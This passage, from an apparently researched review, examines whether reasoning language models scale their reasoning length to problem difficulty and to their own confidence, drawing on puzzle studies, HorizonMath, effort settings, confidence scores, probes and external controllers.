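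Their training method, CARE, adjusts length only when length appears to affect accuracy. The training program sorts 16 attempts at a question by length and compares the accuracy of the shorter eight with that of the longer eight. If the shorter ones did better, the reward penalizes length. If the longer ones did better, it includes a bonus for length, and if there was no difference, it depends only on correctness. The table shows the results for Qwen3-4B, averaged over the four sets of problems.

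| Reward in further training | Correct | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 52.7% | 11,078 |
| Correctness only | 54.8% | 7,767 |
| Higher charge on problems usually solved | 54.9% | 7,389 |
| Charge based on a difficulty-dependent token budget | 44.1% | 11,811 |
| CARE | 57.4% | 6,907 |

CARE did best, but the correctness reward alone produced about four fifths of the saving in tokens. The signal for a single question is also noisy. When He and colleagues recalculated it from eight of the 16 attempts, it matched the original only 74 per cent of the time where the original had indicated a change. Their figures imply that the original signal indicated a change on no more than about a fifth of questions.

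CARE's comparison roughly measures whether more reasoning is worthwhile, which a model would need to know to regulate its effort well. But as with the solve rate, the training program makes the comparison, using answers that the model won't have after training.

### Settings, budgets and routers

*Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) groups methods for limiting reasoning by when the decision about how much to reason is made. With routing and fixed budgets, that happens before the model starts, and with early exit it happens while the model is reasoning. Whether models regulate their own effort depends more on who or what makes the decision than on when it is made.

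With a token budget, the user sets a maximum number of reasoning tokens, which software can enforce by inserting the end-of-thinking marker. In a method called s1, as Kleinman and colleagues describe it, the software can also extend reasoning by adding the word "Wait" whenever the model would otherwise stop before reaching the requested length. According to Anthropic's *Effort*, token budgets still work on Claude Opus 4.6, but the company plans to remove them, and Opus 4.7 no longer supports them.

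Effort settings have taken their place. Anthropic offers five, from low to max, and describes them as "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget". AWS's guide *Adaptive thinking* lists the same levels for newer models such as Opus 5.5. A setting affects the whole response, including how many times the model calls outside tools. Anthropic's software writes the chosen value into the prompt as text, much as GPT-OSS receives a line about its reasoning level. Users can also add a sentence such as "Please think hard before responding", though Anthropic warns that the effect can depend on the exact wording.

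Within a setting, Anthropic lets the model decide how much to reason, an arrangement it calls adaptive thinking. On the low setting, Claude skips reasoning for simple tasks. On medium it may skip it, on high it almost always reasons, and on the top two settings it always reasons and chooses only how much. Anthropic describes these levels in words rather than token counts. It says the choice depends on the complexity of the request and on whether reasoning would improve the answer, but this description can't establish what the model's decision depends on.

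A router is a separate program that reads each request and sends it to a quick model or a reasoning model, or turns reasoning on or off. Kim and colleagues write that GPT-5 and Claude both rely on "black-box routing" to avoid excessive reasoning. This conflicts with Anthropic's account of Claude, in which the model makes the choice itself. A user who sees only the answer and the bill would find it hard to tell whether a router or the model made the choice.

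If a reasoning model writes 5,000 tokens for every request and a router sends it only the hard ones, the service as a whole will use more tokens on harder requests even though the model does not adapt to difficulty. The same pattern will appear if people choose a high effort setting for hard problems. To find out how the model itself responds to difficulty, someone studying the service from outside has to use a single model, keep the setting fixed and vary the problem.

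### What higher settings do to tokens and accuracy

*The Reasoning Tax* (Wani, Dholakia and Ellison, 2026) compares effort settings using data from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. Each comparison's score is the change in accuracy divided by the factor by which tokens increased. This table shows the approximate factors implied by those scores.

| Model and change of setting | Test | Tokens multiplied by | Change in accuracy, in points |
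|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, medium to extra high | Competition mathematics | 2.3 | +2.3 |
| GPT-5.2, medium to extra high | Programming | 3.3 | −0.5 |
| GPT-5.2, medium to extra high | Multiple-choice knowledge | 5.9 | +1.5 |
| GPT-5.5, high to extra high | Graduate-level science | 1.7 | +0.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, high to max | Graduate-level science | 2.7 | −1.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, high to max | Very hard expert questions | 1.6 | +2.4 |

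The changes in accuracy are small. The mathematics test has 30 problems, so a gain of 2.3 points amounts to less than one extra problem solved. The two drops are also small enough that they may be due to chance.

For GPT-5.2, the same change of setting roughly doubled the tokens used on competition mathematics and multiplied them almost sixfold on knowledge questions, where Wani and colleagues argue that more thinking can't recover a missing fact. If the model regulated its effort by the value of computation, we would expect it to put most of the extra effort where each token raised accuracy most, but it seems to have done the opposite. These figures are averages over whole tests, though, so they don't show how GPT-5.2 divided its tokens among the questions within each test.

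Gong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question*, found a much larger drop. They tested OpenAI's o3 on stories that require tracking what one character believes about another's beliefs. Its accuracy fell from 83.8 per cent at the lowest effort setting to 69.3 per cent at the highest. On two other tests of social reasoning, the setting made hardly any difference.

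Gong and colleagues conclude that long reasoning is harmful on complex tasks of this kind, but a limit on output length could instead explain their result. Wherever they could adjust it, they limited the models' output to 2,048 tokens, roughly 8,000 to 10,000 characters of English. Errors by DeepSeek-R1, another of their models, clustered at that length. The limit may have caused some of these errors by cutting the model off before it could answer. If the limit applied to o3 as well, higher effort would have caused more such failures even if the extra reasoning was sound.

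## Whether longer reasoning goes with harder problems

For a given model and effort setting, reasoning traces usually get longer as problems get harder, up to a point. On the hardest problems, many models write less. The pattern also depends on whether "harder" means more steps, a lower solve rate or a higher difficulty rating from people.

### Puzzles of adjustable size

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) tested reasoning models on four puzzles that can be made larger without changing the rules.

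| Puzzle | Task | Fewest moves | Accuracy collapses at about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move n disks to another peg, one at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one | 2ⁿ − 1 | 7 or 8 disks (127 or 255 moves) |
| Checker Jumping | Swap n red and n blue checkers in a row with one empty space | (n + 1)² − 1 | 4 of each colour (24 moves) |
| River Crossing | Ferry n actors and their n agents, never leaving an actor with someone else's agent unless their own is there | 11 for three pairs | 3 pairs (11 moves) |
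| Blocks World | Rearrange n blocks into a given stack | Roughly proportional to n | 30 blocks or fewer |

Each model gave 25 responses at each puzzle size, and a simulator checked every move. The main comparison of reasoning length covers three models from early 2025: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini. Claude and DeepSeek-R1 could write up to 64,000 tokens.

In most combinations of model and puzzle, reasoning length first rose with puzzle size, peaked near the size where the model stopped finding solutions, and then fell. That size differed between models. The fall was largest in o3-mini and smallest in Claude, and the models were mostly well below their token limits when it happened.

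This counts against the simplest form of the task-steps account. Ten disks take 1,023 moves, about four times as many as eight disks, so a model that wrote down every step would write about four times as much. A defender of the account could reply that the models had stopped following the procedure by then, and there is some support for this. Claude could make more than 100 correct moves with ten disks, yet it went wrong before move 50 with twelve. The models also failed at about the same sizes when the prompt included a complete solution algorithm.

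### Output limits and impossible crossings

Lawsen (2025), who credits Claude Opus with most of the writing, soon replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that the models failed because they ran out of tokens, not because they lacked the ability. At about 10 tokens per move, listing every move takes 40,950 tokens for 12 disks but 81,910 for 13, which is over the limit. The original experiments included puzzles this large, and Shojaee and colleagues removed all those with more than 12 disks from a revised version of the paper.

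But the collapse came much earlier. The list for eight disks takes only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen accepts that most models failed well before they reached the limit, and suggests that they chose to stop early. In one replication, a model ended its list early with "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". Stopping early may explain some of the shorter responses, but it doesn't explain the wrong moves, because the moves in an incomplete list can still be correct.

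Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, which has 32,767 moves. They nearly always succeeded, in under 5,000 tokens, though there were few trials. So the models knew the procedure, even if they couldn't write out every move, and the amount of reasoning a puzzle takes depends heavily on the form of answer requested. Using the number of moves to measure complexity assumes that the model will list them.

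The other objection was correct. The original study included River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs and a boat for three people, which have no solution. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) gives the general rule that a boat for k people, where k is 3 or less, can take at most 2k − 1 pairs across, so a boat for three can take five. Shojaee and colleagues dropped the impossible cases and pointed out that most models already failed at three pairs, which need only 11 moves. That puzzle used a boat for two, so by the same rule it has a solution.

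The collapse in accuracy therefore stands despite both objections, at least for these models. The fall in reasoning length does too, because it began well below the token limits and appeared in several puzzles. However, River Crossing provides less evidence than it seemed to, since only the results for two to five pairs still count.

### Unsolved mathematics

Newer models show a similar but less regular pattern on research mathematics. *Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (Wang, Motwani and colleagues, 2026) presents HorizonMath, a set of 113 problems with four levels of difficulty. The ten problems at level 0 have known solutions, and the rest are unsolved. The researchers judged that existing techniques would probably be enough for level 1, that level 2 needs significant new insights, and that solving a level 3 problem would be a major breakthrough.

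The models ran at their highest effort settings, usually with one attempt per problem. The table shows the average output in thousands of tokens.

| Model | Level 0, failed runs | Level 0, all runs | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 79.1 | 62.8 | 63.5 | 61.8 | 54.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 31.3 | 26.8 | 24.3 | 22.1 | 19.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 101.7 | 84.3 | 81.9 | 81.6 | 73.9 |
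| GLM 5.1 | 65.6 | 56.1 | 67.9 | 59.5 | 59.4 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 60.9 | 59.2 | 53.7 | 60.6 | 64.1 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | – | 34.9 | 51.2 | 40.9 | 26.9 |

DeepSeek's output fell by 13 per cent from level 0 to level 3 and Gemini's fell by 26 per cent, but Kimi's rose by 8 per cent. GPT-5.4 Pro's output was highest at level 1 and lowest at level 3, a rise and fall like that in the puzzle study.

The fall is steeper among failed runs, at 31 per cent for DeepSeek, 36 per cent for Gemini and 27 per cent for Claude. The first five models in the table solved nothing above level 0, so their averages for levels 1 to 3 contain only failures, while quick successes lower the average at level 0. DeepSeek solved three of the ten problems at that level in an average of 24,700 tokens, and its seven failures averaged 79,100. Much of its fall therefore depends on those seven runs, and a different seven could have given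 quite a different figure.

The models wrote less on harder problems but didn't try fewer approaches. Wang and colleagues counted keywords that signal a change of strategy in the traces of the three models whose reasoning they could read. For DeepSeek, the rate rose from 1.16 per 1,000 tokens at level 0 to 1.81 at level 3. Multiplying by average length gives roughly 73 changes per problem at level 0 and 99 at level 3. Kimi's rate more than doubled, from 1.45 to 3.41. The researchers think models give up on each approach sooner when the problem is hard. Keywords are a crude measure, since a model can write "alternatively" and carry on as before, but very few of the traces were stuck in loops.

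### Hard for whom?

The levels in HorizonMath are the researchers' judgements of how difficult mathematicians would find the problems, and the researchers say these judgements aren't objective. Most of the models solved no problems at levels 1, 2 or 3. By that measure, the three levels were equally hard for these models, so the fall in their output between levels can't reflect a falling solve rate.

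In the same runs, all seven models for which Wang and colleagues report the comparison wrote more on average when they failed than when they succeeded. Claude Opus 4.6, for instance, averaged 82,400 tokens on failures and 43,800 on successes. The seven include several models whose outputs got shorter as the researchers' difficulty rating rose.

*Think Smart, Not Hard* (Sheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) shows the same conflict more clearly in models that answer questions about recordings of speech, music and other sounds. People had rated each question easy, medium or hard, and the researchers added a second set of ratings based on four models.

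By the human ratings, reasoning was shortest on medium questions and longer on both easy and hard ones. By the model ratings, it rose steadily with difficulty, though individual models varied. Accuracy helps explain the dip in the middle. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the four models, got 52 per cent of the human-rated easy questions right, 78 per cent of the medium ones and 56 per cent of the hard ones. The questions that people called medium were the easiest for the model, and they got the shortest reasoning. By the model ratings, its accuracy fell from 96 to 57 to 12 per cent. (Some of that steepness comes from the method, because Gemini helped to set the ratings.)

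The number of steps can also be a misleading measure of difficulty. In the puzzle study, models solved more than half of the Tower of Hanoi puzzles that needed about 100 moves, but failed River Crossing puzzles that needed about ten. Lawsen argues that this is because each Hanoi move follows from a simple rule, whereas other puzzles require search. Shojaee and colleagues reply that an 11-move crossing requires very little search, and suspect that the models had seen few large River Crossing puzzles in training. Neither side tested its explanation. Under either explanation, comparing reasoning length with complexity makes most sense within a single type of puzzle.

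### Long answers to easy questions

Reasoning models can also write far more than an easy question needs. Xingyu Chen and colleagues described this problem in early reasoning models in 2024, in a paper whose title mentions the sum 2 + 3. According to a summary by He and colleagues, the extra tokens brought a negligible gain in accuracy. Those models have since been superseded, but the puzzle study found similar behaviour in Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 2025.

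On easy puzzles, Claude often wrote a correct solution early in its trace and then explored wrong ones. With one to four disks in the Tower of Hanoi, the solutions it considered tended to become less accurate as the trace went on. With five to seven disks, they became slightly more accurate. With eight or more, they were nearly all wrong throughout. Versions of the same models that answer without a reasoning trace did as well or better on the easiest puzzles and used fewer tokens.

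This resembles the image networks that classified a banana correctly in an early layer but labelled it ice cream in the final output. Rewarding only correct answers might produce this behaviour. If rechecking a right answer rarely changes it, training does not penalise the extra tokens, and the habit of rechecking can persist on questions where it doesn't help.

On questions that people rated easy, audio models trained to reason first averaged 51.1 per cent accuracy, compared with 54.7 per cent for models trained to answer directly. Sheng and colleagues attribute the gap to redundant reasoning. But both groups got nearly half of these questions wrong, so the questions weren't easy for the models, and the gap is weak evidence of overthinking.

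Some questions have no answer, and a model that works this out should say so and stop, because further search is worthless. Lawsen claims that models in the puzzle study lost marks for recognising that six pairs can't cross in a boat for three, but gives no transcripts in support. HorizonMath contains questions that may have no answer. One asks for three 10 × 10 grids, each with every digit once in every row and column, such that overlaying any two grids produces each of the 100 possible pairs of digits once. Mathematicians don't know whether three such grids exist, so nobody can currently say whether a long trace on this question is a waste of effort or a reasonable gamble.

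### Task length and distractors

Most problems get harder in several ways at once, so it is useful to vary each source of difficulty separately. *Beyond Accuracy* (Kaiser, Frigessi and colleagues, 2026) does this with CogniLoad, a set of puzzles that describe several people and then list updates of the form "if this is true of someone, change that". The question is about one person's final state. The experimenter can change the number of updates, their complexity, and the share that affects the person in question, with the rest serving as distractors.

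One study measured efficiency in 25 models as the number of correct answers per 1,000 tokens. Increasing the number of updates from 20 to 250 cut efficiency by 70 to 90 per cent in most models. Making the updates more complex also reduced it, mainly between the easy and moderate levels. The share of distractors had a weaker effect, which often reversed direction as the share increased. Efficiency falls both when answers get longer and when more of them are wrong, so we can't tell from these figures alone how much the reasoning traces grew.

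To study length itself, Kaiser and colleagues counted the conditions and relevant updates in each puzzle as units of work, and calculated

κ = average of (work × tokens per unit) / (average work × average tokens per unit).

If κ is 1, a model spends about as many tokens per unit on long puzzles as on short ones. Suppose a model spends 20 tokens per unit on a puzzle with 100 units and 10 per unit on a puzzle with 300. Its total rises from 2,000 to 3,000 tokens, but more slowly than the number of units, so κ is 2,500 / (200 × 15), or about 0.83.

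A κ below 1 could mean that the model has found a more efficient method, or that it abandons long puzzles. Kaiser and colleagues checked for abandonment by leaving out answers that hit the token limit. Among the rest, wrong answers averaged 1.23 times as many tokens as correct ones, so early abandonment can't be the whole explanation.

Models also differ greatly in how many tokens they use for the same work, with averages from 13.7 to 127 tokens per unit. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini were about equally accurate, at 75 and 76 per cent, but Gemini used 14,416 tokens per puzzle and o4-mini 6,232. A trace of 10,000 tokens could therefore be long for one model and short for another.

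### Where length affects accuracy

He and colleagues found that length is related to accuracy mainly on questions that a model solves between a quarter and three quarters of the time, so longer traces on harder problems may not always improve the answers. They tested three sizes of the Qwen3 model on two sets of mathematics questions, one of them at school level. Because some questions need more writing than others, they scored each answer's length by how many standard deviations it was from the average for correct answers to the same question. If the correct answers averaged 3,000 tokens with a standard deviation of 500, an answer of 4,000 tokens would score +2.

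The best scores were near zero or slightly below. On easier questions, only the longest answers did slightly worse than the rest.

Because this is only a correlation, He and colleagues also changed the length of the answers. They trained the smallest model further with a reward for brevity and compared it with the original, question by question. Its answers became shorter at every level of difficulty. Accuracy barely changed on the easiest and hardest questions, but it improved on many that the original had solved between a quarter and half of the time. He and colleagues suggest that extra steps had been leading the model away from answers it had already reached. The training may also have improved the model's mathematics in other ways, so shorter answers may not explain all of the improvement.

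### Giving up or failing to persist

Shorter reasoning on the hardest problems could be sensible, since computation helps little when a model can't solve the problem. GPT-5.4 Pro's output on HorizonMath roughly fits this explanation. The model used the most tokens on level 1 problems and the fewest on problems whose solutions would be major breakthroughs, and it found new solutions to three level 1 problems but none at levels 2 or 3.

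The puzzles are harder to judge. Shojaee and colleagues treat the fall as a limitation, because the models had tokens left and didn't use them. Yet when they raised the total budget by allowing many attempts at the largest puzzles, the models still found no solutions, so more work of the same kind would apparently have achieved nothing. But a patient person with a pencil can solve the ten-disk puzzle by following the rule, and the models could evidently state the rule. If careful work would have succeeded, stopping early was a failure to persist. A paper by He and colleagues cites 2025 research on "underthinking", in which models drop promising approaches too soon.

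The traces sometimes read as if the model has decided to give up. In one failed attempt at a HorizonMath problem, DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote "I'm going to fail. But I must output something", then submitted a guess. Wang and colleagues also noticed hints of time pressure in its traces, although the prompt set no time limit. Such remarks suggest a low estimate of its own chance of success, but they may be phrases the model has learned to write near the end of an unsuccessful attempt, with no influence on when it stops.

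Average token counts can't settle the question, partly because different behaviour can produce the same average. Suppose every run on one puzzle takes 20,000 tokens, while on a larger puzzle half the runs take 30,000 and half stop at 4,000. The average falls to 17,000, even though half the runs became longer. Excluding long runs can also lower an average. Shojaee and colleagues analysed only responses in the requested format, which presumably excluded runs that reached the token limit before giving their moves. Most runs ended well below the limit, so this is unlikely to account for the whole fall in their average.

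Training could also explain why traces shrink on the largest puzzles. If long attempts at a certain kind of problem repeatedly hit a length cap and earned no reward, a model could learn to keep such attempts short without making any judgement about the particular puzzle it is given.

To tell sensible stopping from a failure to persist, an experimenter needs to know what would have happened if the model had continued. One way to test this is to add "Wait" whenever the model tries to stop, as s1 does. If forced continuation raised accuracy on ten-disk puzzles, the model had stopped too soon. If accuracy stayed at zero, continuing would not have helped, but the model might still have stopped for an unrelated reason. Ruling that out would require measuring the model's confidence while it was still working.

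## Whether reasoning length follows the model's own estimate of success

Token counts measure how long a model reasoned, but not how likely it thought it was to succeed. In *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It*, a study from May 2026, researchers asked nine language models to rate their chances of success on 100 problems, then checked whether the ratings correlated with the length of the reasoning.

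### Scores before and after solving

Each model gave two scores between 0 and 1. The first, the feeling of knowing, came before any work. The prompt asked for a gut feeling and forbade calculations, steps and partial answers. The model then solved the problem and gave a second score, the judgment of learning, for how sure it was of its answer. Both names come from research on human memory, where a judgment of learning usually predicts whether someone will remember an item later. "Confidence in the answer" would therefore be a plainer name for the second score.

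The researchers used AUROC to measure how well the scores separated right answers from wrong ones. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The table shows the results for six of the models.

| Model | Feeling of knowing | Judgment of learning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS | 0.76 | 0.87 |
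| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Gemma 4 | 0.53 | 0.66 |

Most of the scores were useful for ranking problems, but their values were often far off. GPT-OSS ranked its answers best, yet its judgments of learning had a calibration error of 0.41. Of the nine models, only Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed all of the study's tests of ranking and calibration.

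The researchers then sorted each model's problems by score and compared reasoning length on the bottom 30 per cent, the middle 40 and the top 30. Anthropic's models often wrote less on problems they had rated highly, as the self-estimate account predicts, but several open-weight models, which anyone can download, wrote more on them. The researchers found no model that consistently reasoned at greater length when its confidence was low.

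These comparisons are between different problems, so even the Claude pattern could arise because the problems those models rated highly needed fewer steps. The inconsistent results don't rule out effort regulation either. A model that regulates its effort well would reason only briefly about problems it has little chance of solving. The nine models solved between 4 and 58 per cent of the set, so many of the problems with low scores may have been too hard for the model concerned. Each band also held only about 30 problems.

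The prompted scores may also differ from whatever signal the model uses to stop reasoning. A model could base its score on the wording of the question while something else determines when the reasoning ends. Sonnet 4.6 gave a feeling of knowing of 0.30 to an easy programming task that involved reading two inputs showing which hand was up and printing one of three words. After writing a few lines of code, it gave a judgment of learning of 0.99. The researchers think the first score reflected whether the model knew that particular problem, not whether it could solve one of that kind.

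However, the solving prompt repeated the model's feeling of knowing and its reason for it, so the model had an estimate available while it worked, even if it had never formed one on its own. Reasoning length still didn't consistently follow that estimate.

### Controllers that act on confidence

The same researchers built an external controller for Sonnet 4.6. They trained a small classifier on the 100 problems to predict from the two scores whether an answer was right. After each attempt at a new question, the classifier either accepts the answer or triggers another attempt, up to four in total. Each new attempt starts with the earlier answers, their scores, the reasons for those scores, and an instruction to try a different method. It leaves out the earlier reasoning, which might lead the model into the same mistake. If there are several attempts, a fresh copy of the model reads them and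 picks one without seeing the scores.

They tested it on 1,859 questions in science, programming and visual reasoning.

| Method | Correct | Attempts per question | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 48.3% | 1.0 | $0.29 |
| One attempt, prolonged with "Wait" | 51.5% | 1.0 | $0.67 |
| Four attempts, a model picks one | 53.7% | 4.0 | $1.42 |
| Controller | 56.9% | 2.4 | $0.78 |

The gain came from questions on which the model's first judgment of learning was low or middling. Accuracy rose from 16 to 42 per cent in the low group and from 36 to 55 per cent in the middle group, but fell from 67 to 64 per cent in the high group. The scores therefore contained information about where more work would help, which the model did not use when it made only a single attempt.

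It is less clear how much of the gain came from that information, because the controller also supplies extra attempts, a prompt to change method and a final selection. On a separate set of 100 questions, the controller got 47.0 per cent right, compared with 45.7 per cent for random retrying with the same average number of attempts and 44.0 per cent for a single attempt. The controller's margin of error was about ten points either way, so this comparison can't establish that the scores improved accuracy. The scores did improve the choice of when to stop. First answers that the controller accepted were right 76.7 per cent of the time, compared with 42.6 per cent under random retrying.

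None of this shows what determines how long the model reasons without help. The researchers' classifier decides when to retry, and it was trained using known answers. It also acts only between attempts. A model might regulate its effort within a trace but never start over, because nothing in its usual setting prompts a second attempt.

The judgment of learning seems to depend more on the question than on how the attempt went. The scores had a typical standard deviation of 0.048 across attempts at the same question, compared with 0.270 across questions. A learned association between kinds of question and levels of confidence would produce this pattern. But the earlier scores were available during later attempts, which may have kept the scores close together.

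Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, found a similar limit with other signals. Eight models answered each of 1,171 questions eight times. Althoubi compared an unweighted majority vote with votes weighted by signs of confidence, such as the probability of the answer's tokens. Across 280 combinations of method, model and question set, no weighted vote reliably beat the unweighted one, and the two kinds of vote picked the same answer 98.5 per cent of the time. Apparently, confidence can help to choose which questions to retry without helping much to choose among the attempts.

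In *MetaCtrl*, Wen, Han and colleagues (2026) used a second language model to control the reasoning model, which doesn't change. At the ends of paragraphs, the controller reads the question and the trace so far. It then lets the reasoning continue or prompts the reasoning model to continue more concisely, give only the necessary steps, or conclude. In training, the controller received a reward when the final answer was right, with a bonus if the trace was short compared with other correct ones. Every wrong answer received the same penalty regardless of length, so training gave the controller no reward for abandoning hopeless problems quickly.

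With a small reasoning model derived from DeepSeek-R1, MetaCtrl raised average accuracy on seven tests by 4.7 points and shortened the output by 53.3 per cent. With a larger model from the same family, which was not used in MetaCtrl's training, it shortened the output by 45.6 per cent on four tests, and accuracy hardly changed. Because MetaCtrl uses only the text and no score, the text must contain usable signs that the work is nearly finished or has become redundant. The reasoning models tended to keep writing after those signs appeared.

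### Planning a budget in advance

*TRIAGE* (Al Nazi and Roy Dipta, 2026) tested how language models plan their effort on a limited budget, as a student does in a timed exam. It covered 20 models, ten of them both with and without extended reasoning, for 30 configurations in all. Each configuration first attempted every problem once, and the researchers recorded whether it succeeded and how many tokens it used. It then saw the problems in groups of about 30, with a budget of half the tokens it had used on that group, and had to list which problems to attempt, in what order, and with how many tokens each. The researchers scored this plan against the recorded runs, without giving the model feedback or having it solve the problems again.

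The score for a plan is

efficiency = (correct answers under the plan − correct answers in random order) / (most correct answers possible − correct answers in random order).

If working in random order would give 10 correct answers and a perfect plan would give 20, a plan that gives 11 scores 0.1 and one that gives 4 scores −0.6.

Those two values match the averages that Al Nazi and Roy Dipta found. Efficiency was 0.10 when the token allocations were advisory, meaning that each problem used as many tokens as it had in the recorded run until the budget ran out. It was −0.60 when the allocations were binding, meaning that a problem that had used more tokens than its allocation in the recorded run scored nothing and still used up the allocation.

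The models allocated tokens so badly that sharing the token budget equally among the problems they had chosen would have closed 57 per cent of the gap between the two averages. Giving each problem its recorded token use plus 20 per cent would have closed 89 per cent. Overconfidence about unsolvable problems can't be the whole explanation, because Al Nazi and Roy Dipta also tested ten configurations on groups made up entirely of problems the model had already solved, and binding efficiency was below zero in 66 of 71 groups.

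The binding rule is harsh. Each recorded token count comes from a single run, and trace length can vary a great deal by chance, so even a model that predicted its typical trace length perfectly would often allocate too few tokens. A model told its limit might also have finished within it. And forecasting a token count is a different skill from stopping at a sensible point. Someone who can't predict how long a crossword will take may still notice when she is stuck.

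The advisory score avoids most of these problems, yet it was barely better than random order. This is consistent with the useful feeling-of-knowing scores in the nine-model study, because ranking chances of success is easier across a mixture of text, code and pictures than within a set of competition problems, and a good plan also requires knowing which of the solvable problems need little computation.

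Extended reasoning raised accuracy without consistently improving the plans, but it helped models recognise unanswerable questions. Across ten models, the average share of these questions that they left out of their plans rose from 26 per cent without extended reasoning to 47 per cent with it.

### Answers that were available early

A prompted score captures only what the model puts into words. Researchers can also train a probe, a small classifier that predicts something from the model's activations (the numbers its layers compute). Some probes predict whether an answer will be right, as in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* by Zhang and colleagues (2025). Althoubi included a probe among the confidence signals, and in six of the eight models it was less reliable on question sets it wasn't trained on.

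Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, trained probes to predict which of four options a model would finally choose. They studied DeepSeek-R1 and the larger GPT-OSS model on two multiple-choice tests. MMLU-Redux consists largely of questions that call for recall, while GPQA-Diamond contains 198 graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics. At each point in a trace, they compared three ways of predicting the final choice:

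- a probe that combined the activations from all the text so far;
- forced answering, which cuts the trace off and makes the model choose at once;
- a second language model that read the text so far and reported whether it pointed to an answer.

On the easier test, the probe and the forced answers often matched the final choice from the start, well before a reader could tell from the text what that choice would be. In one trace, on the meaning of "New World Order", the probe's confidence in the final answer was over 90 per cent as soon as the question ended. DeepSeek-R1 then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times.

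On the harder test, all three methods started with low accuracy and improved together as the trace went on. For DeepSeek-R1, the slope of the reader's accuracy exceeded the probe's by 0.417 on the easier test and 0.012 on the harder one. For GPT-OSS, the differences were 0.435 and 0.227, so on hard questions the probe could still detect that model's answer somewhat before the reader could. How hard the questions are for a particular model seems to matter, because small models derived from DeepSeek-R1 needed more of their traces to settle on answers to the easy questions.

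Boppana and colleagues use "performative" to describe text that continues after the answer is available. *Reasoning Theater*, a summary by Goodfire, the company where most of them work, adds that the word doesn't imply deception. It also reports the results of stopping each trace as soon as the probe reached 95 per cent confidence, much like an early exit between layers.

| Model | Test | Tokens saved | Accuracy, as a share of the full trace's |
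|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Easier | 67.7% | 96.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Harder | 33.4% | 100.8% |
| GPT-OSS | Easier | 61.3% | 94.9% |
| GPT-OSS | Harder | 26.1% | 98.2% |

These results count against a halting rule that ends the trace as soon as the model has settled on an answer. They count less against the broader self-estimate account. The probe predicts which answer the model will choose, not its chance of being right. Forced answering shows what the model would answer at that point, but the model may not have settled on that answer, just as a person can guess correctly on an easy question before settling on the answer. The extra tokens also had some use, since stopping early on the easier test lost 3 to 5 per cent of the original accuracy. As Goodfire notes, a model optimized only for accuracy may do well to continue when it is already confident. Continuing would be wasteful only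 if token use were penalized, and a reward for correct answers alone doesn't penalize it.

DeepSeek-R1 expressed doubt more often when the probe indicated real uncertainty, so the traces weren't all empty repetition. In 215 of 522 traces on the easier test, the probe's confidence began at 90 per cent or higher and never dropped below it. The model reconsidered, backtracked or announced a realisation in 2.0 per cent of paragraphs in those traces, compared with 4.5 per cent in the others. But reconsideration tended to follow shifts in the probe's prediction in some combinations of model and test and to precede them in others, and the pattern changed with the researchers' settings.

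In *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, Ballon, Verbeken and colleagues (2026) also cut traces off at intervals and made the models answer, using five models from the Qwen3 and GPT-OSS families. Accuracy on GPQA-Diamond rose from 31–42 per cent with no trace to 49–73 per cent with the full trace. Random text of the same length barely helped, and a trace from another question usually lowered accuracy, so the benefit came from the trace's content, not its length.

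The probability the models gave their current answer rose along the trace whether that answer was right or wrong. A model that stopped at a fixed level of confidence would therefore stop on many wrong answers too. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) similarly found that uncertainty falls over the course of both correct and incorrect traces. But features such as how steeply and how evenly it fell predicted whether the final answer was right, with an AUROC of up to 0.807 across five models. A controller could use that information, but the finding doesn't imply that the models do.

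### Trace length as a warning of error

If models reason longer when they expect to fail, long traces should be a sign of likely failure, and they often are. *U-Space* (2026) reports that on four tests the median wrong trace was between 1.33 and 4.79 times as long as the median right one, though the lengths of right and wrong traces overlapped heavily. Length was therefore informative about groups of answers, but a poor guide to whether any single answer was right.

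In *Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models*, Devic, Peale and colleagues (2025) proposed using the length of a reasoning trace as a confidence score, with shorter traces counting as more confident. Althoubi reports that the score's AUROC was 0.62 to 0.79 in reasoning models but only 0.56 to 0.60 in models without reasoning training. The link between length and correctness remained when Devic and colleagues adjusted for problem difficulty and for the bias towards length that reinforcement learning can introduce. They concluded that training a model to reason changes how length relates to correctness.

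Althoubi disputes that conclusion. On a set of 500 mathematics problems with open-ended answers, length had an average AUROC of 0.872 in models that were reasoning and 0.878 in models that weren't. Gemma 3 27B, which has had no reasoning training, had the highest value. Althoubi attributes the disagreement to question format. Length had an AUROC of 0.757 to 0.965 on open-ended mathematics but only 0.521 to 0.798 on multiple choice. The earlier study used mostly multiple-choice questions, and answers to these vary less in length. So a model's long answers can be the doubtful ones even if it hasn't been trained to reason for longer when in doubt.

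The same data give reason for caution in treating words of doubt as a sign of error. The number of expressions such as "maybe" and "wait" predicted errors in one model with an AUROC of 0.807. When Althoubi removed the effect of length, the AUROC fell to 0.474, slightly worse than guessing, because longer traces had more room for such words.

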